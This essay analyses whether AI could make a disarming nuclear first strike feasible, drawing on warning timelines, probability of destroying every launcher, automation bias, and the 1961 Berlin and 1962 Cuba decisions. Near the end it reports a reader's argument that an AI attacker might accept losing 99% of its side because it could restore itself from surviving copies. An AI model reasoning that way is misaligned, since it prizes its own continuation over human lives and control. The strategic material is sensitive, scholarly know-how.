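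Kristensen and colleagues think nearly all Chinese warheads are still in storage, so China could have a working warning system but, on an ordinary day, few armed missiles in its silos to launch. Its mobile launchers could still use the warning to escape. If an alert arrives four minutes into an incoming missile's 25-minute flight and a crew needs ten minutes to get moving, the launcher has 11 minutes to drive before impact. At 40 km/h it would get more than 7 km from its garage, and the attacker would have to cover about 170 square kilometres instead of one building. But a launcher that left without a warhead could retaliate only if a warhead also survived and reached it.

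### The attacker's clock

In the worked time budget, the attacker spends 37 minutes preparing the strike after the satellite takes its image, and the defender's warning satellites detect none of this. They detect the launch, so the defender's warning time begins with the 25-minute flight. The 18 minutes that AI saved the attacker all came before launch, so the attacker has more recent data on the launcher's position, but the defender has no less time to respond.

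A defender working at American speed would launch its silo missiles by minute 22, three minutes before an attacking missile with a 25-minute flight time lands. A faulty connection or a leader who asks for one more check could use up those three minutes. But the attacker can't count on such a delay, and the defender could save time by agreeing on its response during a crisis, before any attack.

### Arriving at the same time

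The attacker also has to decide when each weapon should land. Suppose it has submarine missiles that take 15 minutes to arrive and land-based missiles that take 30. If it launches them together, the submarine missiles explode 15 minutes before the others arrive, and every surviving crew knows the war has begun. To make them land together, it has to launch the land-based missiles 15 minutes earlier, which gives the whole country 30 minutes of warning.

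The Scowcroft Commission, which President Reagan appointed to review American missile plans, made this argument in 1983 about a Soviet attack. It noted that Soviet submarine missiles could hit bomber bases quickly, but that the other Soviet missiles would reach the American silos more than 15 minutes later.

Weapons can arrive at different times even if the attacker uses only one type of missile. Two ballistic missiles launched together from the same base land about six minutes apart if one flies 6,000 km and the other 8,500 km. An attacker can correct for distance by staggering the launches, but small timing errors still spread out the arrivals in a large strike. If 200 weapons are timed to land together with a typical error of one minute each, the first and last will land about five and a half minutes apart on average.

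Conventional cruise missiles make the attack much harder to time. At 900 km/h, one takes two hours to fly 1,800 km. To land at the same time as ballistic missiles, they have to leave well over an hour earlier, and if a radar operator spots one or one crashes in a village, the defender may have an hour or more to react. But they don't produce the bright exhaust that warning satellites detect. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* argues that China probably wants to detect cruise missiles and stealth aircraft for air defence rather than to trigger a nuclear launch. A conventional attack might therefore get closer before China's leaders considered a nuclear reply. After the first impacts, they would have to judge, with the attack still under way, whether the rest of it was aimed at their nuclear forces.

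### A full picture or a surprise

Attackers want to locate every launcher before they strike, but also to strike before the defender suspects anything. These aims conflict because the search takes time.

In the earlier example of 100 launchers, if each lost launcher took six hours to find again, the attacker was usually missing three or four and was tracking all 100 only 3% of the time. On the same assumptions, it would wait about two and a half days on average for a moment when it was tracking them all, and that moment would last less than two hours. If the defender has a 10% chance of noticing the attacker's forces each day they stand ready, the chance of discovery before that moment comes is roughly one in five. A defender that discovers the preparations can disperse its launchers and raise its alert. If the attacker strikes at once, it avoids that risk but usually leaves three or four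 launchers untouched.

The US military distinguishes warning that hostilities may be imminent from detection of an actual launch. According to *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026), the Strategic Command instruction says that warning of hostilities may come minutes, hours, days or longer before the fighting, probably from intelligence sources. AI can help a defender find possible signs of an attack, such as submarines leaving port, bombers moving forward and a surge in surveillance or cyber intrusions. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a Pentagon plan for software that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence to find connections that analysts might miss. A defender could use similar software to watch the attacker's bases.

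An attacker can give less warning by using only forces that are always ready. The United States keeps its silo missiles and some of its submarines ready to fire at short notice, so an attack by those alone would need few visible preparations. An attack that also needed bombers, drones, extra submarines and missile-defence ships would be much harder to hide.

### Shorter flights

One proposed way to reduce the other side's warning time is to shorten the missile's flight. Wright and Fetter calculate that a missile from the Russian base nearest to Washington would take about 30 minutes on the usual trajectory and 21 on a depressed one, carrying 80% of its usual payload. In 2005 a US Trident submarine missile flew 2,200 km in a reported 11 to 12 minutes. On the American timetable, a flight that short would end while the president was still deliberating.

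A submarine has to come close to the enemy's coast to get such short flights, and anti-submarine forces are more likely to find it there. The defender can patrol those waters, keep some launchers in the field and move its leaders in a crisis. Flight tests of a long-range missile on a depressed trajectory would be another sign, but neither Russia nor China is publicly known to have conducted one. Many Russian and Chinese launchers are also too far inland for the shortest flights to reach.

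### Attacks on command

An attacker could instead try to kill the people who can order retaliation. Wright and Fetter estimate that attacking the main American command targets might take as few as five warheads, or ten to allow for failures, whereas the United States has hundreds of silos. Israel killed the commanders of Iran's missile force in June 2025, which delayed Iran's retaliation and probably weakened it, but did not prevent it.

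The defender can put a successor in a secure place, as the United States reportedly does when the president addresses Congress, and brief that person on response options in advance. It can also keep command aircraft ready, give officers authority to launch if their leaders die, or arrange for automatic retaliation. The attacker couldn't be sure which of these steps the defender had taken. A strike on the leaders would also kill the people best placed to stop the surviving crews from firing. Little would reveal the plan before the launch, but a government in a nuclear crisis might move its leaders even without specific warning.

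### Cyber interference

A cyberattack might blind the warning system, flood it with false data or block the launch order. Hays treats sophisticated intrusions into military networks as a danger sign in themselves, and his example of a crisis begins with them. The United States guards against such attacks by using several separate systems. Satellites and radars detect an attack independently, and the launch order travels by satellite, ordinary radio and very-low-frequency signals that reach submarines underwater.

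If data lines or computers fail, sensor crews can report by voice. In the regional part of the warning network, crews must immediately report any outage that lasts, or seems likely to last, more than two minutes. An attacker that disables a sensor just before a strike may therefore alert the people it wants to surprise.

Hayes points out that regional and national warning share satellites and ground stations, so one hidden flaw could affect both. But an attacker can't test a cyberattack against the complete system without risking discovery, and a software update could remove the attacker's access the night before the strike. Cyber interference might add a few minutes of confusion to an already fast strike, but it would be a poor basis for assuming that nobody will give or receive the order to launch.

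### Attack from orbit

A fractional orbital bombardment system puts a nuclear warhead into orbit, then uses a small rocket to bring it down before it completes one orbit. The Soviet Union had such a system in service from 1968 and began dismantling it in 1982. Interest revived in 2021, when China reportedly sent a glide vehicle around the world and down towards a target.

Wright and Fetter examined what such a weapon could do to the United States. If a country launches it openly on a missile, satellites detect the launch as quickly as any other missile launch. Because the weapon stays low, at about 120 km, it arrives around ten minutes sooner than an ordinary missile, and radars detect it later. This cuts the time for relocating leaders and choosing a response from about 20 minutes to ten. The defender may not know the exact target until about two minutes before impact. Wright and Fetter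 conclude that this would heavily strain American decision-making but still leave time to retaliate.

A country that disguised the weapon as a satellite could shorten the warning much further.

| Method | Warning before impact | Time from first launch to impact |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary missile | About 30 minutes | About 30 minutes |
| Orbital weapon, launched openly | About 20 minutes | About 20 minutes |
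| Disguised, on one satellite rocket | 8–9 minutes | 30–70 minutes |
| Disguised, on two satellite rockets | About 4 minutes | 10–12 hours |

The last row shows the drawback of simultaneous arrival. With two rockets, each weapon can pass directly over its target and come down quickly. But the attacker has to launch the rockets hours apart, partly to avoid suspicion, and then wait until both weapons are in the right place. For 10 to 12 hours, the plan would depend on nobody working out what was in orbit.

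Such an attack could also deliver only a few warheads. Reaching orbit takes extra speed, and bringing the warhead down takes another rocket, so a missile could carry less than a third of its payload on an ordinary path. Satellite launchers can lift more, but several launches close together would raise suspicion. In Wright and Fetter's examples, one or two rockets carry about ten to two dozen weapons. That is enough to attack a few command centres, but not Russia's 198 mobile launchers and its silos.

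The preparations could give the attacker away. Countries usually publish a notice to pilots two or three days before a space launch. The United States could announce that in a crisis it would shoot down any satellite launched without notice. An attacker might get round this by publishing a notice early and repeatedly postponing the launch, as often happens with real satellites. The attacker could also hide its launch among many others, since there were 303 American, Chinese and Russian space launches in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020.

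Testing would be harder to hide. On the orbital paths in the study, a warhead absorbs 1.6 to 2 times as much heat as on an ordinary ballistic path, so a cautious government would want to test it. The United States would probably detect the test. Wright and Fetter suggest banning such tests and setting strict rules for announcing satellite launches. They don't consider the weapon a revolutionary advance, but they worry that fear of it could push governments to decide faster.

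### AI in early warning

AI could give the defender more time to think. In the American timetable, the president's briefing ends at minute 10 and the decision is due by minute 17. If software had a reliable assessment ready by minute 3, the president would have 14 minutes to deliberate instead of seven. Hays argues that clearer data could allow longer conferences with more people. But radar confirmation would still come at minute 10, because the warheads first have to rise into the radars' view.

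AI could also remove some false alarms. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reject false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare a suspicious flash with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or detect unusual sensor behaviour. Faulty equipment and human mistakes have caused serious alarms before. In 1979 a training tape made American screens show a Soviet attack, and officers convened a threat assessment conference before recognising the error.

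Recognising a missile is easier than knowing why somebody launched it, and Agahi notes that software may lack the political context to judge the reason. Slovic and Lin (2026) add in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could speed up escalation and overload leaders with information. With only minutes to decide, a president may understand the situation less well after ten assessments than after a single briefing.

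The saved minutes also help only if the government uses them to check the warning. The 2011 American instruction that Hayes analysed shows how urgency can weaken such checks. For short-range missiles in a war zone, commanders accept more false reports to get faster warning. In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to release a missile report, but in a crisis the site commander may reduce this to one. A country that fears a very fast disarming strike might be tempted to run its nuclear warning the same way.

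Base rates matter here as much as they do in the search for launchers. Suppose the chance of a real nuclear attack in a given year is one in 1,000, and the satellites would detect any real attack but also produce a serious false alarm in one year out of ten. A satellite alarm by itself then means a 1% chance that the attack is real. Now suppose radar would also detect any real attack, and would wrongly confirm only one in 1,000 of the satellites' false alarms. When both report an attack, the chance that it is real rises to 91%.

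If software merges the two data streams and the satellite alarm influences how it interprets the radar data, the radar might wrongly confirm one false alarm in ten. The chance that a confirmed attack is real then falls to 9%, although the screen still shows two sensors in agreement. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Chinese experts want to fuse data from different sensors and are optimistic that AI can tell real alarms from false ones. The foundation warns that this could undermine the practice of requiring independent confirmation. China could avoid the problem by using AI on each sensor's data separately and having officers compare the results.

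## How sure a leader would have to be

A leader deciding whether to order a disarming strike would have to act on a number that staff or software had worked out. An adviser who says "we are 99% sure" could mean any of these:

- target confidence, the chance of destroying one particular launcher;
- force confidence, the chance of destroying every launcher;
- confidence in the estimate, meaning how far the leader can trust the calculation behind either number.

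Better sensors and software mostly improve target confidence. Whether the attacker escapes retaliation depends on force confidence, which is usually much lower.

### From one launcher to the whole force

If the attacker has a chance p of destroying each launcher, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that none of N launchers survives is

force confidence = pᴺ.

If an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. On average, one launcher survives. The chance that exactly one survives is also about 37%, the chance that two survive is 18%, and the chance that three or more survive is 8%.

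For a 95% chance of destroying all 100, p has to be about 99.95%, which means missing one launcher in 2,000 instead of one in 100. Since all six steps of the kill chain have to work, each would have to succeed about 99.99% of the time.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | None of 28 survives (China's DF-41s) | None of 100 survives | None of 198 survives (Russia's launchers) |
|---|---|---|---|
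| 95% | 24% | 0.6% | Under 0.01% |
| 99% | 75% | 37% | 14% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.95% | 99% | 95% | 91% |

A leader who trusted missile defences to stop a few missiles might accept that some launchers would survive. With a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, the chance that no more than two survive is 92%.

### When the whole picture is wrong

These figures assume that each launcher escapes independently of the others. But the attacker could be wrong about the whole force at once. The defender may have a tunnel complex that nobody has found, or may have been feeding false messages into a radio network that the attacker thinks it has secretly broken into. The attacker's sensors may also make the same mistakes as one another.

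Let w be the chance of such an error, and suppose the strike always fails if there is one. Then

force confidence = (1 − w) × pᴺ.

If w is 10%, force confidence can't exceed 90%, even if the attacker is certain to destroy every launcher it is tracking. With 100 launchers and p at 99.95%, force confidence is 86%. Halving the miss rate for each launcher would raise it to 88%, while halving w would raise it to 90%. Once tracking is this good, the attacker gains more from checking its assumptions than from improving its tracks.

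AI could help with those checks, for example by comparing the number of launchers on the attacker's list with fuel deliveries, crew numbers and factory output, and flagging a mismatch. But this would only find the kinds of error somebody thought to look for.

### Why nobody can test the whole estimate

An attacker can test many parts of a disarming strike separately, by firing missiles on a test range, running its detectors on pictures of known vehicles and practising how to pass orders. But it can't rehearse the complete strike against the real adversary, who would notice and might fire.

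One perfect rehearsal would prove little, because it would take 59 complete successes in a row to show with the usual 95% confidence that a plan works at least 95% of the time. An air force can practise 59 times against its own trucks, but its crews will hide them only in ways that its own officers have thought of.

Good calibration on individual launchers doesn't establish how often software will locate all of them at once. Suppose it tracks 100 launchers for 100 nights, reports 99% confidence in each position, and is wrong 100 times out of 10,000, which makes it perfectly calibrated. If the errors are scattered at random, it has all 100 positions right on about 37 nights. If the errors all fall on one night, when the defender ordered every crew under cover, it has all 100 right on the other 99 nights.

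An attacker striking on a random night would do much better if the software's errors were clustered than if they were not. But the defender decides when to order its forces to hide, and may do so in a crisis. The software's record of 99% accuracy can't be used to detect this risk, because it is the same whether or not the errors are clustered.

Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative writes in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that past nuclear safety reviews assumed engineers could adequately test the technology and that it would behave largely as designed. She warns that both assumptions may fail for AI.

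### Berlin, 1961

American Cold War records contain some of the few known cases of a leader asking about such odds. In the summer of 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was demanding a new status for West Berlin by December. On 27 July President Kennedy told his military chiefs that the critical point was to be able to use nuclear weapons before the Soviets did, according to notes in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy*. He asked whether he could make that decision without the enemy knowing.

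The existing war plan, SIOP-62, was a massive attack that planners expected to kill 54% of the Soviet population if the full force took part. Carl Kaysen, an economist on the White House staff, proposed a much smaller surprise attack. His *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) listed 88 aim points: 46 home bases for bombers, 26 staging bases and 16 points at missile sites. About 55 bombers would cross the Soviet border at low altitude. He expected a quarter of them to drop out on the way, a figure he called "quite arbitrary", and the remaining 41 to release their first bombs within 15 minutes of each other.

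Kaysen saw "a fair probability of achieving a substantial measure of success". He also wrote that, without further work, it was hard to say how successful the attack would be or how confident anyone could be in that estimate. Anywhere from none to nearly all of the Soviet weapons could survive and reach their targets. A few megatons on American cities would kill 5 to 13 million people.

According to his appendix on SIOP-62, a single weapon had, on average, a 57% chance of reaching its target and exploding. Planners assigned several weapons to many of the targets, which raised the average chance that at least one would explode at a target to 87%. If that figure had applied to each of Kaysen's 88 aim points, with independent failures, about 11 would have escaped on average, and the chance of hitting all 88 would have been one in 210,000.

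Planners wanted more certainty for the most important targets. The historian David Rosenberg, cited in Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), found evidence that they sought up to 97% certainty for the first 200 aim points. Even at 97% for each, the chance of hitting all 200 would have been about 0.2%.

More weapons would have helped, but Kaysen's plan relied on surprise, and the raid had to be small enough to get through undetected. With weapons that worked 57% of the time, a 95% chance of hitting all 88 aim points would have required nine weapons per aim point, or nearly 800 in total.

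Confidence in the estimate itself was also low, because American agencies disagreed about how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union had.

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missile launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| 1960 | CIA 150, other agencies 50 to 200 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 |
| 6 September 1961 | "A few" to 125, depending on the agency |
| 21 September 1961 | 10 to 25, with the Air Force at about 50 |

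The 1960 forecasts come from a CIA memo, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). In September 1961 General Cabell, the CIA's acting director, wrote in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor, September 6* that the official estimate of 50 to 100 was "probably too high". The lower estimate two weeks later, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), rested on much better evidence. But it claimed good coverage of only a little over half of the most likely deployment areas, and two of the five confirmed or possible missile complexes had not been suspected before.

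*Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19* contains Kennedy's questions for General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bombers. Kennedy wanted to know whether adding the missiles aimed at Europe would make the attack too large for surprise, whether he could stop an attack once it had begun, and what would happen after a false alarm. None of the declassified questions is about the chance of destroying the whole Soviet force.

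When they met on 20 September, Power said that the United States had usable photographs of only 10% of the Soviet Union, and that since these showed 20 launch pads, there might be many times more elsewhere. Two of the other generals disputed both the 10% figure and his conclusion. Kennedy asked how quickly the Soviet Union could launch its missiles. A week later he learned that it would take 5 to 10 minutes if they were fuelled and the crews were on alert, but up to three hours from routine standby, according to *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr 2001).

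Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was more doubtful about the longer term. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, he defined a "full first strike capability" as the ability to reduce Soviet retaliation until it could not severely damage American people and industry. He called this "almost certainly infeasible" because the United States could not destroy submarines at sea or enough of a large, hardened missile force. He also gave Kennedy ranges of estimates. For 1965, he calculated that American forces hitting back after a Soviet attack would destroy 71% of hardened missile sites on optimistic assumptions, 16% on middling ones and 1% on pessimistic ones.

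The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Lyman Lemnitzer, tacitly rejected Kaysen's limited strike in October. According to Burr, this left Kennedy with no military alternative to the massive attack in SIOP-62. Khrushchev dropped his deadline the same month, so Kennedy never had to decide, and nobody can tell from this case what odds he would have accepted.

There is also weak evidence that the military offered Kennedy something better. The American Prospect (1994) published a record of a July 1961 briefing, which it described as an assessment of plans for an American first strike, and added that some Air Force and CIA leaders apparently expected to have enough missile superiority for such a strike in late 1963. But the report behind the briefing, which the National Security Archive (2014) published in excerpts, is about a Soviet surprise attack that kills 48 to 71 million Americans outright.

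### Cuba, October 1962

A year later, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and Kennedy's advisers were divided between a conventional air strike and a naval blockade. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1962), General Maxwell Taylor, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued at a meeting on 20 October that this was the last chance to destroy the missiles before the Soviets hid them. Later in the meeting, McNamara warned that a strike would destroy at most two-thirds of them, and that the Soviets could fire the rest.

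The next morning Kennedy questioned General Walter Sweeney, who would have commanded the strike. Sweeney planned to send six aircraft against each known launcher, about 250 sorties in all. According to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), Sweeney was certain of success but thought the strike was unlikely to destroy even all the known missiles. Taylor told Kennedy that the best they could offer was to destroy 90% of the known missiles.

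Kennedy's advisers recorded the 90% figure differently. In the meeting notes, it is the share of known missiles that the strike would destroy. But CIA director McCone (1962) wrote in *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense* that the strike could not give "absolute assurance" of destroying all the missiles, and that McNamara and Taylor "indicated a 90 per cent probability". A reader could take this to mean a 90% chance of destroying every missile. If each of about 30 known missiles had an independent 90% chance of being hit, the chance of hitting them all was about 4%.

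The list was also incomplete. American analysts had located about 30 missiles but assumed there were about 48. Destroying 90% of the known ones would have left 21, including the 18 they had not located. The threat was smaller than this suggests, because a missile needs a launcher and the Americans knew the sites of 36 of an estimated 40 launchers. The CIA also thought only 8 to 12 missiles were ready for use.

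Kennedy chose the blockade and ordered the military to be ready to strike at any time from Monday morning. One of his advisers later said in Time that Sweeney's answer settled the matter. Sweeney had admitted that "one or two or five" missiles might be left, and no president would knowingly take that risk.

This probably gives the answer too much weight. Kennedy had already said on 20 October that he was ready to order a blockade. His brother Robert, the attorney general, opposed a surprise attack because it would resemble Pearl Harbor and could lead to nuclear war. McNamara, Taylor and Sweeney also expected an air strike to end in an invasion. The lack of certainty strengthened a case Kennedy already found persuasive.

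His advisers also underestimated the Soviet force in Cuba, which the 90% did not take into account. McNamara put the number of Soviet personnel there at 6,000 to 8,000. Historians later learned that there were about 42,000, with short-range nuclear weapons that they could have used against an invasion. Even a perfect strike on the missiles might therefore have led to nuclear war.

### How people treat a machine's confidence

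Kennedy could question the general who had planned the strike. A leader today might get the estimate from software, through officers who can't fully explain it. One risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and stop looking for evidence against it.

In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that usually warned them of problems. When the aid gave no warning, these students missed about 41% of the problems their instruments showed. Students without the aid missed about 3%.

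In a more recent experiment using a military task, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then let them change their answers after seeing advice from a person or an AI (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024). People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. This suggests that a short training course could leave an officer more prone to automation bias than no training. But the participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for wrong answers.

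Some operators have trusted automated systems that were wrong, and others have doubted them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile crews shot down a British and an American aircraft. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system worked largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust it. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that American missiles were on their way and gave the alert its highest reliability rating. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov reported it as a false alarm because he knew the system was new and expected a real attack to involve far more than the five missiles it showed.

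Petrov could compare the computer's answer with his own idea of what an attack would look like. A leader would find it harder to check a claim that software has found all 100 launchers, because a launcher the software missed looks the same on the screen as one that doesn't exist. A display of 100 tracks, each marked 99.95%, would also encourage a leader to mistake confidence in each target for confidence about the whole force. The 99.95% may itself be wrong, as with the Air Force recognition program that reported 90% confidence but was right about 25% of the time.

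A leader may well first see such numbers in an intelligence briefing. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon has used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran, while AI for nuclear operations is "taking a back seat". Williams argues that keeping a person in charge of the launch decision is therefore not enough. If leaders rely on assessments that AI produced, or have too little time to do anything else, it is unclear how much control they really have.

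### Settling for lower odds

A leader who believes nuclear war is about to start may accept much worse odds than 95%. Power told Kennedy in 1961 that if general nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first. Kaysen wrote that the choice might be between his raid and SIOP-62, rather than his raid and peace. Even a raid that partly failed could look attractive compared with SIOP-62. Taylor similarly recommended bombing Cuba immediately while admitting the strike would miss some missiles.

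The condition for a worthwhile first strike, given in the discussion of peacetime and wartime dispersal, doesn't require near certainty either. It depends on whether striking would do less harm than waiting. That comparison depends in turn on the chance that war is coming anyway, and a leader's estimate of that chance could also be badly wrong.

The same software might estimate both the chance of war and the share of launchers being tracked. If it misclassified a large exercise as preparation for an attack, it would raise its estimate of the chance of war. Since the launchers in the exercise would be out on familiar roads, it might also report that it was tracking nearly all of them. A single error would then give the leader both a reason to strike and the confidence to do it.

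Overconfident advice could also lead an attacker to attempt a strike it has no real ability to carry out. Say a leader is willing to strike if the chance of destroying all 100 launchers is at least 80%. The staff multiply together the chances of destroying each launcher and report 95%, so the leader orders the strike. If there is also a 40% chance that the staff are wrong about the whole force, the real chance of destroying all 100 is 57%.

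Advisers can be overconfident without any software. Shortly after noon on 20 October 1962, Taylor told the other chiefs that he would promise Kennedy "every reasonable chance of hitting all those missiles", according to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 20*. Two hours later, at the White House, he spoke of an opportunity to destroy all of them. A day later, after Sweeney had gone through the plan in detail, he offered to destroy 90% of the known missiles. A leader with only minutes to decide would have no time for such a review.

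## Why partial success may leave the attacker worse off

A strike that destroys most but not all of an enemy's nuclear weapons can leave the attacker worse off than if it had not struck. Suppose the defender has 200 warheads that can reach the attacker's cities, and the strike destroys 190. The defender fires the other ten and destroys ten cities. If the attacker had waited, it might have been hit by all 200 warheads, but there might also have been no nuclear war.

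Partial success is worse for the attacker than complete failure only if it makes the defender much more likely to fire. If the defender would fire all its remaining warheads in either case, an attacker that destroyed 190 of 200 would be better off than one that destroyed none, because it would face ten warheads instead of 200.

A partly successful strike could leave the attacker worse off if it kills leaders who might have held back. Suppose ten warheads would do 60% as much harm as all 200. An attack that fails completely, perhaps because its missiles malfunction, leaves the defender's leaders alive with all 200 warheads and under less pressure to hurry. If there is a 50% chance that they retaliate with everything, the expected harm is 50% of what the full arsenal could do. A more effective attack kills the leaders but leaves ten warheads on launchers whose crews have orders to fire if they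 lose contact. The expected harm is then 60%.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote some of the main Cold War works on deterrence, argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that destroying a government's control over its forces may make them less effective, but may also leave nobody able to surrender or stop the war (extracts in Isegoria's *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic*, 2026). He thought the choice was not obvious without detailed knowledge of the enemy's command system.

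The main claim, that the attacker would have done better to wait, depends on four premises:

- the surviving weapons can still reach their targets;
- the defender will use them;
- the first few warheads to hit cities do a large share of the harm that the full arsenal would do;
- war was not certain if the attacker waited.

### The strike-or-wait rule

The test from the discussion of wartime dispersal combines these premises if it compares harm instead of numbers of warheads. Striking pays only if

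H(S) < q × H(W),

where H(S) is the expected harm from the survivors, H(W) is the harm from the full arsenal and q is again the chance of war if the attacker waits. Daniel Ellsberg, then at RAND, called the value of q at which the two sides are equal the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). If ten surviving warheads would do 60% of the full arsenal's harm, and the defender would certainly fire them, the critical risk is 60%. A leader who puts the chance of war at 30% would double the expected harm by striking. One who puts it at 90% would cut the expected harm by a third.

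If the defender might not fire, H(S) has to be multiplied by the chance that it will fire. At a 50% chance, the critical risk in the example falls to 30%.

### How much harm the first few warheads do

Counting warheads treats them all as equally harmful. The table shows how much this assumption matters for a full arsenal of 200 warheads. The right-hand column assumes that each successive ten warheads do 60% of the harm left to do. If the defender is sure to fire, each percentage is also the critical risk.

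| Warheads that survive | Share of full harm, if every warhead does the same | Share of full harm, if the first ones do most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 9% |
| 4 | 2% | 31% |
| 10 | 5% | 60% |
| 20 | 10% | 84% |
| 30 | 15% | 94% |

In the right-hand column, an attacker that destroys 170 of the 200 warheads avoids only 6% of the harm. Destroying 20 more avoids another 34%. Software that raises an attacker's success rate from 50% to 85% therefore adds very little protection, unless the attacker can also find nearly all the remaining warheads.

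Glaser and Fetter (2016) provide some evidence that the first few warheads would cause a disproportionate share of the harm. In *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, they calculate that ten 200-kiloton warheads on the centres of the ten largest American cities would effectively end economic activity in metropolitan areas that produce more than a third of the country's GDP. The loss of ports, power and communications could spread the damage much further.

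Counting deaths can give a lower critical risk. Glaser and Fetter quote a 1960s defence secretary's memo about using a first strike and missile defence to reduce American deaths from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million. The remaining deaths would be 8–33% of the original total, so the critical risk would also be 8–33%. Estimates of deaths also depend on which weapon effects they include. American planners once thought that killing 20–25% of the Soviet population would take 200 one-megaton warheads. A later calculation that included fires found that 70 could kill 20%.

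The average number of survivors can be misleading too. A strike certain to leave 20 warheads leads to 84% of the full harm in the right-hand column. A strike with a 90% chance of leaving none and a 10% chance of leaving all 200 also leaves 20 on average, but its expected harm is only 10%. An attacker could rationally prefer this gamble to reliable partial success if its leaders trusted the 90% estimate.

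All of this assumes that the attacker's leaders want to protect their cities. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay about whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, argues that an AI might accept losing 99% of its own side because it could restore itself from surviving copies. Ten warheads would do little to deter such an attacker.

### The case for damage limitation

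Damage limitation means destroying enemy weapons to reduce the harm they can do in a war, without expecting to destroy them all. A leader who considers it already fears a massive attack. Glaser and Fetter describe the leader's choice as between "possibly suffering a first strike and definitely suffering a second strike".

If the full arsenal would kill 100 million people and a leader is 95% sure that it is coming, waiting leads to 95 million expected deaths. A strike that leaves the enemy ten warheads, enough to do 60% of the harm, leads to 60 million. On those numbers, striking saves 35 million lives on average even though it fails to disarm the enemy.

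McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in 1969 that ten bombs on ten cities would be "a disaster beyond history". Glaser and Fetter point out that his judgment is compatible with damage limitation. Almost no leader would start a war that cost ten cities, but a leader who expected to lose a hundred might prefer to lose ten. Talmadge (2019) likewise cautions that American interest in limiting damage from China concerns the worst case and does not mean the United States intends to start a nuclear war.

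Glaser and Fetter nevertheless think that the United States should give up trying to limit damage from China. Green, Long and colleagues (2017) debated this with them in an exchange of letters. Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist, objected to their search for a threshold below which damage limitation becomes meaningful. He argued that any president would want to save as much of the country as possible, so any reduction in harm has value.

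Brendan Green and Austin Long argued that the ability to target mobile nuclear forces can be useful even without a strike. In a crisis, each side tries to show that it is more willing to risk nuclear war. An adversary may back down if it believes that the United States has some chance of limiting the damage from such a war and is therefore more willing to risk one.

Glaser and Fetter accepted the logic but thought the advantage would be small if the United States still stood to lose many cities. They also questioned the value of a programme that would cost hundreds of billions of dollars per decade to save people who would then face famine and disease in a ruined country.

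China can also respond by building more missiles. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagines a defender that wants 100 missiles to survive an attack in which each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying one. If the defender has 200 missiles, the attacker needs just over 200 to leave fewer than 100. If the defender has 800, the attacker needs more than 2,400. In 2016 Glaser and Fetter counted about 45 Chinese missiles that could reach American cities. According to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), China now has roughly 600 warheads of all ranges and may have 1,500 by 2035.

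### Missile defence against the survivors

The argument for damage limitation is much stronger if missile defences can intercept the remaining warheads. The 44 American ground-based interceptors would be enough to fire four at each of ten warheads. Glaser and Fetter assume that each interceptor has a 30% chance of hitting, whereas Pimpale uses 55%.

| Chance that one interceptor hits | Warheads that get through, out of 10 | Share of full harm |
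|---|---|---|
| No defence | 10 | 60% |
| 30% | 2.4 | 19% |
| 55% | 0.4 | 4% |

At 55%, there is a 66% chance that no warhead gets through. Because the share of harm is also the critical risk, even a modest defence could make a strike look worthwhile at much lower odds of war.

But the table assumes that the interceptors fail independently, when they are likely to share weaknesses. In space, they have to tell the warhead apart from decoys and debris that follow almost the same path. If decoys fool one interceptor, they may fool all 44. With a 50% chance of such a shared failure, the expected harm rises to about 40% in the middle row and 32% in the bottom row.

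Glaser and Fetter write that China could also defeat the interceptors by attacking the forward radars that help tell warheads from decoys, or by exploding a nuclear weapon in space to disrupt radar and blind the interceptors' infrared sensors. They conclude that an effective defence of this kind against China is extremely unlikely. A badly damaged force might struggle to coordinate an attack on radars, but decoys travel on the missile, so a single surviving launcher could still use them.

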